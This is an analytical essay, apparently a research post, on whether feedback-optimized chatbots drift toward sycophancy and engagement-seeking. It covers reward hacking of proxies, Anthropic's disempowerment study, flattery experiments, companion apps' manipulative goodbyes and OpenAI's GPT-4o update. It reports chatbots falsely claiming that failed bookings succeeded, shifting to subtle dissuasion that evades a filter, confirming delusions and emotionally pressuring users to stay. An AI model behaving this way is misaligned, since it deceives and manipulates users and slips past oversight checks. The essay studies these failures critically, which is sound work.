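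Developers can also collect new ratings during training, so that the reward model learns about the odd answers the chatbot has started to give. Gao and colleagues calculate that covering the same distance in k rounds, with new ratings for each, raises the true reward by β·d·log k compared with a single round. With the illustrative values used above, four rounds would raise the true reward at d = 40 from 3 to about 17. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which nobody had checked, and new ratings from people who like flattery will still favor flattery.

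Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that gains in the proxy are real gains if the machine leaves everything else unchanged. For a chatbot, this might mean increasing the number of hearts while holding accuracy and safety steady. Meta tried something similar by including helpfulness and safety in the score alongside hearts, but both declined. Because the score was a weighted sum, a gain in hearts could outweigh a loss in either. A fixed minimum for each quality would be closer to the theorem's condition, but a company can only set one for qualities it knows how to measure.

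Their other proposal is to keep changing the proxy so it always covers what people currently care about most. They showed that this works if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and doesn't interfere when people adjust its goal. Neth objects that this requires people to measure every feature sooner or later, and if they could do that, they wouldn't need a proxy. He prefers the more modest rule of optimizing the best proxy available and stopping when things seem to be getting worse. This only requires people to notice the direction of change, although Neth admits that can be hard when the effects are slow to appear or have several possible causes.

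Remedies tested directly on flattering chatbots have worked less well. Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This barely reduced how much the chatbot encouraged harmful habits, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, so a company relying on those tests would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

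The researchers then had a second language model read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. This often helped, sometimes a lot. But in the conversations about harmful habits, the chatbot still learned some bad behavior from borderline cases that the filter let through. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned instead to raise doubts about whether the user should travel, which was much harder for the filter to detect. A user who decides to stay home may never learn that the booking system was down, because they won't get to the airport and discover that they have no booking.

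## Whether people approve of answers that serve them badly

The third step in the argument is that people's own feedback fails to correct the proxy. It failed in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, but they had designed users who rewarded bad advice. Whether it fails in practice depends on how real people rate such advice.

Users could correct a chatbot through feedback even if most of them never noticed the harm, as long as enough of them did and went back to change their ratings. Suppose that 70% of users give a thumbs-up to a flattering answer and 60% to a candid one (both numbers are invented). If more than one in seven of those who liked the flattering answer later regret it and withdraw their thumbs-up, its approval falls below the candid answer's.

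### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs of what they call situational disempowerment. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really theirs, or act against their own values. The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might wrongly convince them that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure them into ranking economic needs above the forest when they normally wouldn't. Or they might be short of time and ask it to draft a public comment, which then fails to express what they think.

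A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these distortions. They compare this to a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. That control creates the potential for disempowerment even if the doctor always acts in the patient's interest.

The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The table gives the approximate rates Anthropic published. It also includes user vulnerability, which tended to accompany disempowerment but isn't a form of it.

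| What the model rated | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| User vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |

Mild cases include ordinary flattery and questions like whether to send a message now. In a severe case, Claude might confirm a delusion about a government plot, or a user might hand over decisions in many parts of life. Users count as severely vulnerable if they are in something like an acute crisis. Moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of the total. Severe cases are rare, but at the same rates, a chatbot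 with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs.

These rates are rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. Opus came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, where rating a moderate case as severe is an error of only one level. Moderate potential to distort actions was about fifty times as common as severe potential, so if Opus had rated 2% of the moderate cases too high, those mistakes could account for the whole severe category.

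They also looked for signs that this potential had become real, which they call actualized disempowerment. In about one conversation in 2,100, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In about one in 5,600, a user seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they then regretted. Some wrote, "It wasn't me." The researchers found no cases in this sample where a user's value judgments had actually become distorted.

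These figures probably miss some cases, because people who regret something a week later seldom return to the same conversation to say so. But the figures may also include things that would have happened without Claude. Someone who already believed that their neighbors were spying on them might have confronted the neighbors without a chatbot's encouragement, and the study has no comparison group to test this.

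Users usually asked for the answers they got. When Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, it most often did so by agreeing with them, and rarely by making up facts. Typically a user looked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built on it, so most of these conversations grew more extreme. Conversations in which users handed over moral judgments or decisions were usually steadier, with users repeatedly asking whether they had been wrong or what they should write.

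### How users rated the conversations

The researchers examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a thumbs-up more often than average. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so differences in how people rate subjects such as coding and relationship advice don't fully explain it.

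When there were signs that the harm had actually happened, ratings stayed above average if users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but were well below average if they seemed to have acted or made a value judgment against their own values.

The low ratings are less reassuring than they look. The researchers used regret as one sign of actualized harm, so it isn't surprising that these users were unhappy. The ratings do show that people will mark down a chatbot when they realize it has harmed them. But someone who believes a false story doesn't realize this, and may be grateful to the chatbot for showing them what they think is the truth. Ratings therefore seem to be a reasonable check on harms that people notice, but a poor check on false beliefs.

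The comparison is limited because each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid one. They may have liked Claude's patience or warmth, and might have liked it just as much if it had disagreed with them. People who rate conversations may also differ from other users.

In the same feedback data, potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, though it stayed below 10% of rated conversations. The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took several months, which suggests the new models weren't the only cause. More people were discussing risky subjects, but the rates also rose within those subjects. Users may also have become more willing to talk about their troubles.

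Better models may also have changed which conversations people rate. Suppose people rate 1,000 conversations in a month, 500 of them to complain about failed tasks, and 30 of the 1,000 are potentially disempowering. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100, the sample shrinks to 600 and the same 30 conversations rise from 3% to 5% of it, without anyone being worse off. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has been declining from one generation of its models to the next. The rising share is a reason to keep measuring, but it is weak evidence that chatbots were getting worse.

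### What a preference model rewards

Users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are only one input to training. Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models, a "preference model" trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, would push Claude toward disempowering people.

The researchers had Opus write 3,600 conversations in which a user invites a disempowering reply, for example by asking Claude to confirm a claim, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote up to 32 replies to each, and the preference model selected the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more replies would have raised the share of disempowering selections if the model rewarded disempowerment and lowered it if the model penalized it, but the share barely changed.

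Users tended to rate the risky conversations more favorably, but a preference model trained on broader standards did not. A company can therefore avoid training its users' tastes into its chatbot. However, the preference model also did nothing to remove the behavior, so a chatbot that had picked it up elsewhere would have kept it through this part of its training.

The test also depends on a debatable definition of disempowerment. When a user asked Claude to settle a moral question, a direct answer counted as disempowering, while referring the user to their own values did not. Many people would call a direct answer helpful. The model that graded the replies also sometimes treated identical advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know best."

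### People who hear that they were right

Anthropic's data can't show how flattery affects people because nobody assigned users to flattering or candid conversations. Cheng and colleagues made such assignments in three experiments with 2,405 Americans.

The study first measured how often 11 models explicitly endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On open-ended requests for advice, the models did this much more often than humans, who did it in 39% of cases. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. On statements describing harmful or dishonest actions, they endorsed the action 47% of the time.

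The widely quoted figure that models affirm users 49% more often than humans is best read as a gap of about 49 percentage points. The researchers chose Reddit posts whose writers humans had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate on those posts was zero, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The figure also leaves out replies that took no clear side. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice produced a reply that counted. According to the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the models judging the Reddit posts could only answer that the writer was or wasn't in the wrong. Most people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel get a longer and vaguer answer.

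In the first two experiments, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged at fault in a conflict, then read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to treat the person's behavior as either justified and morally acceptable or unjustified and morally unacceptable.

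| Effect of the supportive reply, compared with the critical one | Imagined conflicts | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologize or repair things | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Intention to use the source again | 13% higher or more | 13% higher |

Participants also trusted the supportive source more and rated its answers 9% to 15% higher. In an exploratory analysis of letters participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support. Telling people the reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but the reply influenced them just as much. A warmer tone made no difference to their judgment of the conflict, so the damage doesn't seem to come from friendliness.

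This is the clearest evidence that people can prefer an answer that harms them, but the experiments compared flattery only with a chatbot that condemned the participant. They had no neutral version, and the researchers found that people tended to take neutral replies as support. Some of the measured effect of flattery may therefore be the effect of criticism. Companies face a choice between flattery and a tactful reply that expresses understanding of the user's side and then asks how the other person felt, but the experiments didn't test which of these people would prefer.

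The researchers deliberately asked about real conflicts that were ambiguous and had fairly low stakes. Nobody knew who was right, so some participants who became more confident may have had good reason to. We also know only what people intended to do a few minutes after a single conversation, because nobody checked later whether they had apologized or gone back to a chatbot.

### Companion apps at the moment of goodbye

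Some companies learn from how long users stay, but people can stay without liking it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They tested six apps with 200 short conversations each, using GPT-4o to play the user. Five of the apps used emotional tactics to keep the user from leaving in an average of 37.4% of their replies. Some of these replies complained that the user was leaving too soon or said the companion needed them. Others hinted at something interesting the user would miss.

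The rates were 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.ai, 13.5% at Chai and zero at Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Chai had the lowest rate of the other five even though its developers had described training chatbots for engagement, so such training doesn't necessarily lead to frequent clinging. The test also can't show where the behavior came from. Companies may have written it into their characters, or the models may have learned it from ratings or romance novels.

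The researchers then tested whether these replies keep people in the conversation. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and sent a goodbye, then got one of six replies. People who got a polite farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the chatbot wrote that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Even a reply in which the chatbot described grabbing the user's arm kept people for 63 seconds.

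Some people stayed because they were curious about the hint, others because they were angry and wanted to tell the chatbot off, and many out of politeness. They didn't stay for enjoyment. Of 250 participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Chai's simplest training signal would have counted even a message like "You can't stop me" as engagement.

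In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to give up the app on a 100-point scale. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 43 after the hint about one more thing, 70 after the companion said it needed them, and 74 after it grabbed their arm. A company that tracked lost users would have a good reason to remove the clinging and the grabbing, but no reason to remove the hint, which also worked best.

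The harm in these experiments was slight, since even the most effective reply took up less than a minute and a half of people's time. But the experiments illustrate how feedback can correct a chatbot selectively, because users punish tactics they recognize as manipulation and leave in place those they don't mind or don't notice.

### Trials that lasted weeks

One conversation can't show whether approval lasts or whether people end up better off. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

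Trial participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one helped or hurt overall. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion report, also notes that 28 days may be too short for a meaningful change and that assigned topics may have made the conversations unnatural.

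People randomly assigned the engaging voice talked for about six minutes a day, compared with a little over four for people using text. With time spent held constant, they were slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text users, although the advantages of voice faded with heavy use. These results don't fit the simple view that whatever engages people harms them.

An average can hide a small group that does badly. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports that, across nearly 40 million interactions, emotional use was rare and concentrated among a few people. A trial of a thousand ordinary adults may include very few of them.

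Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer to testing whether approval predicts what people think later. They adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to one that joked, confided in the user and claimed to have feelings. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

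In the first session, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points, because ratings had fallen for the warmer versions and risen for the colder ones. At that rate, the gap would have closed about 11 sessions later, though such effects often level off. Participants never found the warmer versions more helpful. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences used in training overestimate how much people will like this behavior in the long run.

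By contrast, participants grew more attached to the chatbot as the weeks passed, reporting more sadness about parting from it, especially with the warm versions. The warm versions also made people more interested in future AI companionship. After a month, these versions had no measurable effect on emotional health or loneliness, although they slightly improved people's mood right after each conversation.

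About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependence. Most of them would probably have done so with a cold chatbot too. The pattern appeared in about 25% of people who got a warm version and 21% of those who got a cold one, a difference of one person in 23. The difference was one in 11 between people who discussed emotional subjects with a warm version and those who discussed politics with a cold one.

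These results suggest that a company would get a more accurate answer if it asked people how much they liked its chatbot after they had used it for a month, rather than on the first day. If it instead counted how many people came back, it might mistake attachment for satisfaction, and waiting longer could make this mistake worse.

Some harms may not show up in any rating of an answer. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and met more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would normally have gotten from AI. The two-week group was still less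 lonely two weeks after the experiment ended, though only 442 participants answered the follow-up survey.

Giving up AI had no significant effect on participants' mood or broader well-being, and they all knew whether they had given it up, which may have influenced their answers. The result also isn't about flattery. If it holds up, though, people can be right to approve of every answer and still lose something by asking a chatbot so often. They couldn't report that loss with a thumbs-down, because no particular answer was bad.

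### Mistake or preference

One objection is that people may like these answers because they want them, and that researchers shouldn't call them harmful. Sharma and colleagues accept that their ratings might reflect "a robust human desire to defer," and they don't consider deference harmful in itself. People follow their doctor's advice and let GPS replace their sense of direction, and are often better off for it. Someone who asks Claude to write a breakup message may have thought about the breakup for months and only want help with the wording, but a model rating the transcript could easily count this as handing over a decision.

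Comfort can also be worth having for its own sake. A person who lost their job this morning may want to hear that it wasn't their fault and save the honest assessment for next week. They have more information about their own life than a Reddit voter or a language model has, so it would be presumptuous to use either one's judgment to correct their ratings. Users can also be critical of the answers they get. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted an AI system's moral advice when it came with a bad justification.

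But a preference deserves this kind of respect only if people know what they are getting. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, participants described the flattering chatbot as fair, objective and free from bias, and they mentioned objectivity about as often as those who had talked to the critical one. Someone who wants comfort and gets it has made no mistake, but these participants seem to have thought they were getting a second opinion, when the chatbot would have taken their side whatever they had done.

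To separate the two explanations, researchers could have people rate a conversation about a quarrel, then reveal that the chatbot had instructions to agree, show them a candid answer, and let them change their rating. The ratings should drop if people had mistaken flattery for judgment, but most should stay the same if they only wanted comfort. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift once people can see the flattery. They told their participants about the instructions at the end of the study, so they could easily have asked for a second rating.

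Researchers could also ask users beforehand whether they want comfort or candor, then randomly decide which to provide. If people who had asked for candor gave flattery higher ratings, they would be poor judges of whether they had gotten what they wanted. People who asked for comfort, liked it and were still glad of it a month later would be good evidence that approval can be a reliable guide to what serves people well.

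Checking later whether people regret their decisions requires a comparison group, because people also regret following good advice when things turn out badly. A 30% regret rate among people who talked to a flattering chatbot would mean little without the rate among people who talked to a candid one. The trials so far have measured loneliness, attachment and mood, but none followed people long enough to find out whether they had made better or worse decisions about their jobs and relationships.

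Even if users' ratings reflected what they really want, feedback could still fail to correct harms to other people, who don't rate the conversation. For example, someone may sincerely prefer a chatbot that takes their side in every quarrel, and may never regret it, even if a friend is left waiting for an apology.

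## Who decides what chatbots are optimized for

The first difference between chatbots and the gradual scenario is that identifiable people choose the metrics for chatbots, so they can choose better ones. When users reward a flattering chatbot, the company that makes it can still overrule them. The best-documented test of this is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that OpenAI released in April 2025.

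### Return visits become a measure of success

OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023, a few months after its release, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025). Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Nick Turley, who had joined from the consumer technology business to develop products that made money, told them that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use. He said this was controversial. Until then the company had cared about whether its demonstrations were impressive, and some colleagues asked why it would matter if anyone used them.

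Tracking usage was a choice, and a fairly ordinary one, since it is hard to improve a product without some idea of whether people use it. But by April 2025, when Turley was overseeing the GPT-4o update, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. OpenAI had also hired thousands of people, many from companies that try to keep users on their screens, so probably fewer of Turley's colleagues would ask why the metric mattered.

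### How OpenAI built and chose the update

For each GPT-4o update, OpenAI tested many small changes to the training separately, then combined them. The April update changed how the model used memory, newer data and feedback from users. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

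Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose training gives each answer the score

(1 − w) × P + w × T

where P is the primary signal, T is the predicted thumbs rating, and w is the weight on thumbs. A candid answer has P = 0.8 and T = 0.6, while a flattering one has P = 0.6 and T = 0.9. Suppose w starts at 0.2 and each of three changes effectively adds 0.1. Anyone who tests one change alone will see the candid answer win, by 0.74 to 0.69. With all three changes, w is 0.5 and the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70. The staff would have approved every ingredient, but nobody would have chosen flattery.

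Engineers made many versions of the update with slightly different recipes. They kept a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then tried these on some of ChatGPT's users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH also did well on OpenAI's stored test questions, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI had safety tests that could block a launch, but they mostly covered ways a malicious user could do harm.

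Finally, OpenAI had experienced staff talk to the model, a step it calls a "vibe check." Some of them thought HH felt off, although it had done well on everything the company measured. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because a few experts didn't like how it behaved. It launched the update, finished the rollout by April 25, and began withdrawing it on April 28.

### Where the two accounts differ

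OpenAI published its main account a week after the launch, and the Times published its investigation that November. The two accounts give the same order of events but differ on several points that matter for judging how free the choice was.

| | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| What bothered the testers | Some were more concerned about tone and style; some said the model felt slightly off | HH was too eager to keep talking and to validate the user |
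| Whether they identified sycophancy | Nobody explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing, though staff had discussed the risk for a while | The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone created a Slack channel to discuss it |
| What counted in HH's favor | Users who tried it liked it | Users preferred its responses and returned more often |
| What went wrong in training | Several changes together weakened the primary reward signal | OpenAI gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked |

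The disagreement over sycophancy matters most because it bears on whether OpenAI launched the model without understanding the fault or despite a specific warning. In one account, nobody had identified the problem, while in the other, a team had already set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both could be literally true if the testers discussed sycophancy on Slack but never raised it as a formal objection. OpenAI had an obvious interest in describing the warning as vague, and employees speaking anonymously may have wanted to seem farsighted. But three employees described the channel, and a company could easily disprove such a claim if it were false, so it deserves some weight.

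OpenAI and the Times also differ on why the model was chosen. OpenAI says it looks at usage patterns in live tests, but its explanation of the launch mentions only that users liked the model. According to the Times, HH also won on daily return visits. If so, OpenAI used an engagement metric to select the flattering model, though neither account suggests that it trained the model on return visits. Nobody has published how much each result counted, so HH might have won on users' preferences alone.

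The accounts differ less about training. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days before the main one, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. This is close to the explanation in the Times. Giving more weight to feedback would also have weakened the primary signal.

### Code Orange

In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. OpenAI had by then replaced GPT-4o with a less validating model, and he wrote that this safer version wasn't connecting with users. According to four employees, he also wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen." The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by year's end. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, so a 5% increase would add many millions.

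That goal didn't require flattering users, because a company can also gain daily users with faster answers, new features or advertising in more countries. Quartz reports that Google's chatbot, Gemini, was catching up on quality, and that in December Altman raised the alert from code orange to "code red," the most urgent of three levels. TechRadar's *Sam Altman declares a ‘code red’ for ChatGPT as Gemini usage surges* adds that he paused work on advertising and other projects so that staff could make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. He postponed a source of revenue to improve the product, so the company doesn't seem to have been trying to get as much money as possible from its users.

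Still, Turley blamed the safer chatbot for part of the problem in his message, which must have made it harder for anyone at OpenAI to argue for more restraint. Around the same time, Altman announced that ChatGPT could act more like a friend again and that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with it. Gizmodo mentions these plans right after the 5% goal, but the timing doesn't show that one led to the other. Altman's stated reason was that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and some users had complained that the safer model was cold.

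### What the companies said in 2026

In October 2024, Altman told an audience at Harvard that he hated ads, that combining them with AI was "uniquely unsettling," and that he saw them as a last resort. Tubefilter (2026) recalled these remarks when OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would have ads. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), a January post by Fidji Simo, an executive, lists the company's principles for the change, including that ads would not influence answers and that user trust would come before revenue. Simo also wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

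A company could keep that promise and still optimize for return visits. Someone who sends 5 messages every day will see more ads in a week than someone who sends 20 on Monday and then stays away, even though the daily user's sessions are shorter. In March, a host on BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026) asked Turley to divide 100 points among the metrics he watches. He said he would put all of them on long-term retention, reasoning that people who still come back after three months must be getting their problems solved. He also said that the true measure of success is whether people achieve their goals, and that there is no single thing to optimize for.

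Retention after three months is a much better test than a thumbs-up after a few seconds. But in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, some people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, and they would count as successes in a retention figure. OpenAI takes return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, and its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (June 2026) described people who used it more often as having deepened their use. Anthropic is suspicious of the same figure. In *Claude is a space to think*, it promises to keep ads out of Claude, partly because even clearly separate ads would give it a reason to optimize for time spent and return visits, and it notes that the most useful conversation might be a short one.

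OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) and *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) don't repeat the promise about time spent, but they don't withdraw it either, so the omission may not mean much. The second announced in August that ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. It also called trust the company's "North Star" and said that the company's measures of trust had stayed strong, but gave no figures. More than 100,000 advertisers had used the platform by October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

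The ads probably gave OpenAI less reason to encourage emotional dependence than critics feared, at least at first. Ad revenue of $1 billion a year is less than a dollar for each of its more than one billion weekly users, while the cheapest US subscription costs $96 a year. In most campaigns, advertisers pay for clicks or for results such as purchases, which favors conversations about what to buy. During the first tests, OpenAI also kept ads away from mental health and other sensitive topics, so long conversations about them earned it no ad revenue.

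Zoë Hitzig, the researcher who resigned over the ads, expects the first ones to follow OpenAI's principles, but she argues in an essay reprinted by DT Next that the business will create strong incentives to override those principles later. Her example is Facebook, which once promised that users could vote on changes to its policies and later eliminated the votes. OpenAI's investors may add to the pressure. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026) reports that the company had to justify a valuation of $852 billion ahead of an expected stock market listing.

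Meta is more open about wanting people's time. In *2026* (2026), a January post about its business, Meta celebrates a 7% increase in views of ordinary Facebook posts and double-digit growth in the time Americans spend watching its videos. These figures describe Meta's feeds, but the company has started to connect its chatbot to those feeds. Gizmodo reports that outside the European Union, Meta uses people's AI chats to choose which ads and posts they see. One critic told Fortune (2025) that this probably gives Meta another financial reason to keep people chatting.

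Meta's newer product could give the company a different incentive. In September it launched Muse, an agent that carries out tasks for people. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as free for most needs, with paid plans for people who want more. Bell's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per user than the company's apps. If people pay an agent to do tasks for them, Meta can make money without holding their attention, although it would still want them to depend on the agent.

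Attachment is much of what customers of companion apps pay for. Replika, an app for making AI friends, used OpenAI's technology in 2020. When it began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to cope with depression and suicidal feelings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an argument inside OpenAI between employees who thought the arrangement with Replika was too risky and others who thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. The companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI at the time, later said that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

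### How free the choice was

The April launch is good evidence that people were still in charge. Other versions had passed the same tests, and OpenAI could have kept the existing model for another month. Nothing in either account suggests that a competitor, an investor or the model itself forced the company to release HH that week. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and accepted that interpreting users' feedback was its own responsibility. In the later stages of Christiano's scenario, nobody would be able to make such a decision or take the blame for it.

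Anthropic's behavior also suggests that companies have some freedom. It looked for the situations in which Claude was most likely to flatter people who asked about relationships, and made training data from them. Anthropic reports that the next version, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often in such conversations as Opus 4.6. But this restraint costs Anthropic less money, because it earns its revenue from business contracts and subscriptions, and its chatbot had a small fraction of ChatGPT's users. Anthropic has also left room to change its promise about ads, saying it will explain its reasons if it ever needs to revisit the policy. The same choice by a company that depends on a mass audience would be stronger evidence.

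On the other hand, the way OpenAI made its decision closely fits the early stages of Christiano's scenario, in which people pursue measured goals at the expense of unmeasured ones. HH had good ratings and a good return rate, while the testers had only a feeling that something was wrong. I doubt anyone at OpenAI would have said that return visits mattered more than honesty, and under the company's own rules honesty mattered more. Honesty lost because nobody had a measure of it to weigh against the ratings and return rate.

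The evidence that restraint puts companies at a competitive disadvantage is weaker, and it comes from October rather than April. Turley saw that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, but users may have disliked its coldness more than its candor, and a chatbot can be warm without agreeing with everything. Google seems to have gained ground mostly by making a better product. El and Zou's experiment supports the general worry, since their models usually became less honest when they competed for an audience, but it didn't involve companies deciding what to release.

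Pressure can also influence decisions without anyone giving an order. After OpenAI's trial with the MIT Media Lab linked heavy use to worse outcomes, the company's safety researchers considered suggesting breaks to people in very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team for this. Some colleagues reasonably objected that the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea made no progress until months later, after reports of severe harm to some users. The decision remained with OpenAI's staff throughout. But if employees stop proposing things because they expect to lose the argument, their managers will have fewer alternatives to choose from.

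The first disanalogy is therefore strong evidence against the claim that chatbots have reached the scenario's later stages. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that they resemble the early stages, because people choose the metrics in those stages too. An ordinary product failure, in which a company trusts the wrong metrics and later regrets it, would look much the same as those early stages.

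### How to tell if the choice has become nominal

Executives who choose growth because they want it are still in control, however much harm it does. To show that they decide only in name, we would need cases where they want something else and can't act on it. Altman's change of course on ads may be an example, since he disliked them and OpenAI was testing them sixteen months later. But he had always left room for ads as a last resort, and he also wanted to offer ChatGPT to people who couldn't pay.

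HH is a single case, and it would help to know how often companies block an update over concerns about its behavior when live tests look good. OpenAI promised to do this after the April launch. A company that blocked 90% of such updates would still launch one in ten, so one launch reveals little about its usual practice. Launching 20 out of 20 would be stronger evidence that a company rarely blocks them, because a company that blocked even 14% would launch all 20 only about 5% of the time. Companies could let an outside auditor count these cases without publishing anything about their models.

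Another sign would be companies with very different leaders ending up optimizing for the same metrics. If Anthropic came to depend on ordinary consumers and then dropped its promise about ads, as its competitors gave up similar promises, it would be hard to believe that the leaders' values made much difference. If a company kept such a promise for years while losing users to less scrupulous competitors, that would be strong evidence that companies have a real choice.

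People also need to understand what they are approving. OpenAI's testers could talk to HH and sense that something was wrong. In a few years, an AI system might propose the reward weights, run the tests and write the summary that an executive signs. An auditor could check whether executives understand what they are signing by secretly submitting a model with a known fault, as airports test screeners with fake weapons. If the executives approved the faulty model whenever the summary looked good, the AI system would in practice be making the decision.

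Outside rules would be a further test of whether people can control what chatbots are optimized for. Hitzig proposes a board of independent experts and users' representatives with binding authority over how companies use conversations for advertising. If a board with broader powers told a company to stop choosing models by how many people return each day, the company might choose them by how many tasks people start each week instead, and still release the same models.

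## Whether the harms are noticed and undone in time

When OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, they noticed at once, and the company withdrew it within days. People who doubt the comparison with Christiano's scenario can cite this as evidence that chatbots' harms are visible and reversible. But other versions of GPT-4o also flattered people, and the model stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026.

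### From the rollback to the retirement

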